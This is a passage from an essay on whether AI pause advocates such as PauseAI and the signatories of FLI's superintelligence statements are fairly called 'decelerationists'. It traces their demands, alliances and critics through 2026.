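The aircraft example works well against "move fast and break things", but it is an odd one for an indefinite pause. Regulators grounded the 737 MAX after accidents, engineers fixed known faults, and the planes flew again. Everybody involved already knew what a safe airliner looked like, but, as Meindertsma admitted, nobody knows what safe superintelligence would look like.

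Elmore and De Simone then accuse accelerationists of two mistakes. One is a category error, in which they put AI in the same bucket as smartphones and the steam engine and assume that it will turn out as well. Elmore had developed this idea at more length in *The "technology" bucket error* (July 2023). She points out that "technology" includes ploughs, hair clips, computer viruses and glucose monitors for people with diabetes, which have so little in common that you can learn almost nothing about one from the success of another. She thinks people who consider all technology bad make the same mistake. She also asks whether bans on chemical weapons have held the world back, and complains that enthusiasts leave weapons out when they count technology's successes.

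Matthew Barnett, commenting on the 2023 essay, agreed that nobody can predict AI's effects from a slogan about technology. But he defended "technological progress is good" as a rule of thumb that strong evidence can override, just as most people think lying is bad without thinking every lie is wrong. He had seen no good argument that catastrophe was likely under normal business incentives. Another commenter, Julian Hazell, replied that someone might think AI has a 90% chance of going well and still find a 10% chance of catastrophe far too high. I think Hazell is right, and his point makes the category error matter less than Elmore suggests.

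 Two people can both judge AI on its own merits and still disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

The other mistake Elmore and De Simone allege is hindsight bias, by which they mean assuming that the next technology will succeed because earlier ones did. "Survivorship bias" would be a better name. Elmore pointed out in her earlier essay that if a technology had destroyed the planet, nobody would be here to count it. The warning is sound, but Elmore and De Simone do not quote any accelerationist who makes either mistake. Verdon's worry about concentrated power does not rest on the record of past inventions, so neither charge applies to it.

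They argue that superintelligent AI differs from every earlier technology because it may have goals of its own. They compare people who dismiss the danger to a Neanderthal chieftain telling the tribe not to worry about the new species on the horizon. They write that calling pause advocates enemies of progress is, at best, like calling nuclear disarmament campaigners anti-progress.

The disarmament comparison shows that someone can oppose one dangerous technology without opposing the rest, but it is less helpful in other ways. Nuclear warheads have no medical benefits, whereas Elmore and De Simone accept that more intelligence might help solve problems such as ageing and disease. Many disarmament campaigners also want to abolish nuclear weapons permanently, while the word "pause" suggests a temporary halt.

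### When would the pause end?

For Elmore and De Simone, solving the alignment problem is "necessary but not sufficient" for resuming work on superintelligence. They list further conditions that people might have to meet before even considering it:

- national and global institutions have safeguards that people have strong reason to trust
- there are plans to keep humans in charge of decisions in areas such as law and politics
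- people have weighed the plausible outcomes against an indefinite pause
- society has plans for effects such as global job loss
- there are plans to keep powerful AI out of the hands of private companies and of countries pursuing nationalist aims
- there is broad consensus for going ahead, for example through a global referendum
- the culture has shifted, so that people think more deeply about the future and care about later generations

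Elmore and De Simone argue that even an obedient superintelligence could leave people with little control over their lives. They imagine humans deferring to it first on hard decisions, then on laws and plans, until it makes every important choice. People might be happy but would be "a domesticated species". Elmore and De Simone also ask whose values an aligned system would follow. They borrow the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity, once safe, takes time to decide what it wants.

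These are serious reasons, and a government could work on several of the conditions. But nobody has ever held a global referendum, and nobody could say exactly when a culture had shifted. If each of the seven conditions independently had an 80% chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting them all in that time would be about 21%, even without counting the need to solve alignment. These figures are invented, and meeting one condition would probably help with others, but requiring so many would still lengthen the pause.

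It also fits badly with PauseAI's own advice. On its page about the risks of a pause, PauseAI discusses Nick Bostrom's worry that fear of AI might grow until all AI development becomes taboo and people never get the benefits. To prevent this, PauseAI recommends stating clearly when development should resume, namely when provably safe AI becomes possible. Elmore said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that pause advocates don't owe companies criteria for resuming, because companies owe the public a reasonable guarantee of safety.

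Elmore has been open about how long she might be willing to wait. On that podcast she asked for a "global indefinite pause" and suggested taking perhaps a century to make sure that AI is safe. She said she would feel much better about going ahead if humanity had explored the alternatives and then voted to take the risk. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she recalled asking the blogger Scott Alexander, who had sorted the positions in a debate about pausing, to list her under "stop". She said that if a fifty-year pause brought no progress on safety, it would be clearer that people should stop for good.

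An indefinite pause need not be permanent, and Elmore told the podcast that an early pause would likely lead researchers to find a safe method and let people get many of the benefits. "Decelerationist" accurately describes her position and PauseAI's on frontier AI, though it somewhat understates them because PauseAI wants frontier training to stop, not just slow down. The word is misleading when accelerationists use it to suggest that she wants less technology of every kind.

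### Technologies that pause advocates support

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, answer the charge on the book's website. *Are you anti-technology* begins with "No" and lists technologies they want more of: nuclear energy, cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them), the enhancement of human intelligence, and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test medical treatments. They would let informed customers risk their own lives on a mad invention. They even approve of London's coal-burning during industrialization, although it gave many bystanders lung cancer, because living standards rose so much.

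This list is more convincing than PauseAI's "techno-optimists" label, because readers can check it against what the two men have argued elsewhere and because some of the positions are unpopular. Andreessen, who also wants more nuclear power, would have few objections to most of it. Yudkowsky and Soares make an exception for superintelligence because it gambles with the whole species, which they distinguish from gambling with your own life or your customers' lives. Their argument depends on the belief that the odds are awful, which accelerationists deny. But it explains how someone can be bolder than most people about technology and still want to halt one kind.

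Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum and a donor to FLI, is harder to classify. He favours speeding up defensive technologies, an approach he calls "d/acc", but has also discussed an emergency brake. Windows Central's *Vitalik Buterin proposes a global soft pause button* quotes him on being able to cut the world's available computing power by "~90-99% for 1-2 years at a critical period". He thought that a year or two of urgent preparation could be worth a hundred years of complacent work. His brake would be far shorter than PauseAI's pause, but it could disrupt ordinary uses of AI that PauseAI would leave alone.

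## How demands and alliances changed the label's fit, 2025–2026

The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for a pause of at least six months. The institute's next big appeal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*, is a single sentence calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, with no time limit. The prohibition would last until the public strongly supports going ahead and there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build superintelligence safely and keep it under control.

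The ban would restrict labs less than the letter's proposed pause in one respect, because they could keep training models far beyond GPT-4 as long as they stopped short of superintelligence. But it could last much longer than six months. FLI named nobody to decide when scientists agree enough to lift it, so a stubborn minority of researchers might keep it going for decades.

According to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter, the Statement came out on 22 October 2025, and its signatories include AI researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Steve Wozniak signed again, as did Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI when he signed the 2023 letter. Other signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The Statement has reached 71,390 signatures,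 including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō.

FLI's press release *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026; the copy on FLI's website is dated March 2026) says that "Rather than slowing down AI development", the people calling for a prohibition want controllable tools for problems in health, energy and education. The denial is hard to accept as it stands, because FLI's preamble to the Statement says many leading AI companies aim to build superintelligence in the coming decade, and a ban on building it would presumably slow them. FLI's claim that most uses of AI would continue is easier to defend.

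FLI has defined superintelligence in two ways. In the preamble, it would significantly outperform all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks. In the press release, it only has to outperform them at "most" cognitive tasks, which a system could do while remaining poor at many others. The ban would therefore take effect sooner under the press release's definition.

Soon after the launch, Mowshowitz argued in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that no reasonable version of the ban would pause AI development, or affect it much, in the next few years. He read the ban as forbidding only steps with a substantial chance of directly producing superintelligence. His view now looks too relaxed, since a year later OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on how far AI may exceed people.

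The signatories disagree on whether anyone should ever build superintelligence. Yoshua Bengio wrote about what it would take to "safely advance" towards it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore called it immoral and "completely unnecessary", but in the same statement he wanted to "rapidly develop powerful AI tools that help cure diseases". "Decel" is a poor description of Moore, because he wants most AI development to go faster and opposes only superintelligence. The signatories also disagree on what to call their demand. Max Tegmark said that experts want to "ban" the race to superintelligence, while Stuart Russell said the proposal was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures.

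### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

Less than five months later, FLI and a new set of allies asked for much more. In early January 2026, about 90 political, religious, union and AI figures met in a New Orleans hotel. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (2026), none knew who else was coming until they entered the room. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) followed on 4 March. In *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*, Hardin (2026) called it a set of principles for "the growing pro-human movement".

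One of the Declaration's 33 principles repeats the Statement's demand for a prohibition on superintelligence, with a small change of wording. Scientists would have to agree that developers "can" build it safely, whereas the Statement required agreement that they "will". The new condition is a little easier to satisfy, because a safe method might exist without every company using it.

Most of the other principles have little to do with superintelligence. The signatories want companies to test chatbots before release, as drug makers test drugs, for harms such as increased suicidal thoughts. They also want labels on AI-generated material, protection for children from emotionally manipulative products, and criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm. A small firm selling an AI companion app would have to obey many of these rules even if it never trained a large model.

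Accelerationists therefore have better grounds for calling the Declaration decelerationist than for calling the 2023 letter that. The letter's two demands to stop work concerned only frontier AI, while the Declaration would put conditions on many ordinary products. These conditions might be worth having, and might even help sales if they made people trust the products more, but some would delay releases. FLI was also campaigning on ordinary products by then. In March 2026 it announced a partnership with Florida's state agencies to protect families from dangerous companion apps.

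In the preamble, the signatories reject a "race to replace" humans and call for "trustworthy and controllable AI tools" that would bring health and prosperity. They also complain about an "influential fringe" that "advocates altering or replacing humanity itself". This description seems to fit Jezos and bayeslord, who would accept nonhuman successors, though the signatories don't name anyone.

By then 908 people and 313 organizations had signed, among them Bengio, Bannon, the DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, the American Federation of Teachers and PauseAI. Tegmark told Dawn (*Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI*) that such a broad coalition was striking at a time of deep polarization. Moshe Vardi, who had disagreed with almost every line of the 2023 letter, signed this one as well. So did Meredith Whittaker, whom David Meyer had described in 2023 as a rare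 person who saw no positive use for generative AI.

The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, part of the main American union federation, signed with a supplementary statement in which it warned against conceding "that AI adoption is inevitable" and stressed the technology's limitations. FLI had never asked anyone to stop using existing systems at work. The unions may not want that either, but they want workers to have a say in when employers deploy AI, which presumably includes the option of refusing.

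FLI supported the Declaration with a survey of 1,004 likely US voters. In the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026), 80% preferred a description of AI that serves people, keeps humans in charge, protects children and prevents concentrated power. Only 10% preferred fast progress with few heavy rules. The comparison was hardly fair, since even Verdon opposes concentrated power and might have hesitated between the two. The question about superintelligence is more useful, with 69% agreeing that it should be prohibited until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and 9% disagreeing. But the pollsters asked people to rate a principle without telling them the possible drawbacks of a ban, so support could fall once opponents made their case.

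### PauseAI finds allies

PauseAI was also widening its alliances. In late February 2026 it marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind with a new group, Pull the Plug, which wants citizens' assemblies to make legally binding decisions about how AI develops. Pull the Plug's founders are Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor, and Frieda Lurken, who also co-founded the climate group Extinction Rebellion. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* put the crowd at about 300 at its peak, and Pull the Plug counted 500 over the day. A PauseAI protest the previous summer had drawn a few dozen.

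Maxime Fournes, the chief executive of PauseAI, listed the concerns of the crowd outside Google DeepMind as safety, ethics, labour, democracy, art and human dignity. "We've all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down," he said. Fournes was asking for deceleration, though "slow down" is milder than PauseAI's policy of stopping frontier training.

He also gave the crowd a reason for organizing around one demand, saying that when people with such different perspectives all say the same thing, maybe it's time to listen. Elsewhere, PauseAI's Matilda da Rui and Fournes argued that a social movement could make efforts to govern AI significantly more likely to succeed. A single demand lets an illustrator and a safety researcher march together without agreeing on whether AI will take jobs or kill everybody, but they may want to slow down different things.

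Some marchers told Transformer that people mostly use AI for frivolous purposes such as making memes, and doubted that its benefits would ever outweigh its drawbacks. Others objected to data centres and their water use. An illustrator had spent six hours making a flag that read "AI is the thief of everything". A musician called Andy suggested a licensing scheme that would authorize only legitimate uses of AI. His scheme is nearly the reverse of PauseAI's policy, which would keep almost all existing AI legal and forbid a few large training runs.

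PauseAI said that most people in the group consider themselves techno-optimists. The presence of these allies does not make that false, because many of the marchers probably belonged to other groups or to none. Transformer's reporter spoke to only a handful of people, so nobody knows how common their views were. One of them, Callum Burns-Curd, has a master's degree in computational intelligence and sounded much like PauseAI's founders. He said he was "not a luddite" but would rather not help bring about human extinction.

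The alliance makes PauseAI's claim harder for outsiders to believe. Verdon told Lex Fridman that people could either accelerate or go back to the forest, and an accelerationist who shares that view could point to the flag as evidence. If PauseAI grows mainly by recruiting from such crowds, its description of its members may also stop being true. PauseAI could reduce the problem by saying at each joint event which AI it wants to keep, though it would probably lose some of the crowd.

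### The break with PauseAI US

PauseAI had less success keeping its own network united. It used to list Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, among the leaders of its national chapters. Da Rui and Fournes later described PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach". Then, in 2026, PauseAI announced that it no longer endorsed that group's leadership.

The dispute was about conduct. PauseAI said it was right to point out harmful actions but wrong to attack people's character, because doing so went against its commitment to nonviolence. It wanted to make it easy for people in AI safety who disagreed with it to change their minds. Elmore has been much less conciliatory. She has written that it is wrong to work for the AI companies or defend them, and that there is no "right" way to deliver this criticism.

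PauseAI's rule is open to question, because people normally judge character by actions, and it is hard to tell somebody they are endangering everyone alive without implying something about their character. Counting harsh words as a breach of nonviolence also seems a stretch. But PauseAI had reasons to be careful about its reputation. In April 2026 somebody tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Fortune reported that PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, faced questions after the attack.

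PauseAI US and PauseAI still want much the same thing. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, Elmore says that PauseAI US works for an international treaty to pause frontier AI until there is representative oversight and development can continue safely. PauseAI also wants a treaty, with safety and democratic control in place before frontier training resumes. "Decelerationist" is therefore no more accurate for one group than for the other, and their break gives no reason to think that either has turned against technology in general.

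### Would a pause ever end?

None of these proposals has an end date, so much depends on whether people would restart AI development after stopping it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a LessWrong essay of 30 November, wolajacy (2026) argues that people probably wouldn't restart it, and that never developing superintelligence would be worse than running a moderate risk of extinction. "If no one builds it, everyone dies," wolajacy writes, reversing the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

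The argument starts from the scaling hypothesis, the idea that AI improves mainly because developers use more computing power. According to wolajacy, that power grows because chips get better and investors spend more on them. Chips improve slowly, with the general progress of civilization. Investment can grow much faster, but it depends on momentum and market sentiment. If a pause broke the momentum, investors would leave and be slow to return. A pause therefore "probably equals an AI winter", a long period of little funding or interest, with only the slow improvement in chips left to drive progress.

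wolajacy offers two pieces of evidence. One is a plot by Séb Krier, on which the apparently exponential progress of AI disappears after an adjustment for the amount invested. The other is the market's reaction when Jensen Huang briefly lost his position at the head of the chipmaker Nvidia in November 2026. The plot supports the claim that money drives progress, but it can't show what investors would do after a pause. The Huang episode shows that they scare easily. Nvidia's board took him back within two weeks, though, so it reveals little about how they would behave after several years.

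Even if wolajacy is right about the winter, it need not last forever. Suppose investors came back after a pause with only a tenth of the money, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years. Cheaper chips would make up the difference in a little over eight years. That delay would be serious, and it could be longer because chipmakers would improve their products more slowly without AI companies as customers, but it would not be the permanent loss wolajacy fears. AI has also come through winters before, in the 1970s and around 1990, although disappointing results caused those, and a legal ban might be harder to reverse.

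Twenty days earlier, the researcher Katja Grace had taken the opposite view in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026). She thinks the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, and compares the worry to a person on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are "probably not going to forget about it". She also thinks the danger of too much regulation is tiny compared with that of too little.

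Grace offers no data, calls her points "very quickly written" and acknowledges that she may be missing something. She argues that a large benefit gives people a lasting reason to come back for it. This is a sensible point about motive, but people can want a technology for decades without getting permission for it. Many people wanted more nuclear power, for example, but American construction stalled for decades.

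Another pause advocate's argument could make accelerationists more nervous. *AI pause the case for ASAP* responds to people who would save a pause for later, when the models are more dangerous. It argues that nobody can stop AI at the exact second stopping becomes important, and that pausing now would "greatly increase the chance we paused again later". That is a benefit to somebody who fears one badly timed acceleration, but to somebody with wolajacy's fears it means that the first pause would make every later one easier.

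Neither wolajacy nor Grace has shown how long a pause would last. Its length would depend heavily on the conditions for lifting it, which vary. A government could check whether a specific safety test had been passed, but people could argue for a generation over whether FLI's "broad scientific consensus" exists.

### New targets for the word

"Decel" works best as an insult when there are only two sides, and by autumn 2026 there were clearly more. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026), an NPR guide to the factions, described "a range of competing voices and ideologies" rather than two opposing camps. Its main picture includes Hinton and Bannon, who both signed FLI's Statement but would agree about little else.

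404 Media had already applied the word to Trump in July 2026, when it wrote that the technology companies that backed him in the hope of acceleration had got "a Decel President Instead". The article begins with Andreessen's 2023 manifesto. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026) had made a similar complaint in June, under a headline that Trump "is shutting down AI". Both outlets were mocking Andreessen's side, so their headlines aren't evidence that accelerationists themselves had started calling Trump a decel. But 404 Media's headline does show that the word was no longer used only for pause advocates, and could now describe a president who got in the industry's way, whatever he thought about extinction.

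In November some accelerationists joined a campaign against Anthropic. The "MisAnthropic Statement" accuses the company of using a reputation for safety to win over investors and the public while it races to build self-improving AI. Its signatories include Verdon and Émile Torres, one of e/acc's best-known critics. In a Gizmodo article, *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic*, Dellinger (2026) joked that accelerationists "do support some AI slow downs."

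The joke isn't quite fair to Verdon. The statement attacks Anthropic both for racing and for lobbying for "self-serving regulation", so people could sign it for opposite reasons. According to Dellinger, Verdon worries that Anthropic will gather power and use safety rules to shut out competitors. He also blames the company for Huang's removal from Nvidia, for which Dellinger found no public evidence. Verdon has opposed a cartel of large AI firms since at least 2023, and he can want one company restrained without wanting AI to slow down. Pause advocates draw a similar distinction when they say that wanting to stop one kind of AI doesn't mean opposing technology.

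OpenAI's leaders have since come close to fitting the label. On 30 November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing that their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web reported the proposal in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Like FLI's Statement, their plan would make further progress depend on safety, but it would rely on an agreement among companies, whereas FLI wants a prohibition.

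Some people now prefer to talk about "pacing" AI. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz discusses an open letter on the idea and quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety and compares a pause to stepping on the brakes, and pacing to declining to bolt a rocket engine onto a car already doing 65 miles an hour. Mowshowitz thinks that most signatories of the letter want AI to go at least as fast as its opponents do, and object only to something far faster. If he is right, the label "decel" fits them poorly. Whether pacing would slow anyone down depends on where the labs set the limits. It would have no such effect if the limits were well above anything the labs could build in the next few years.
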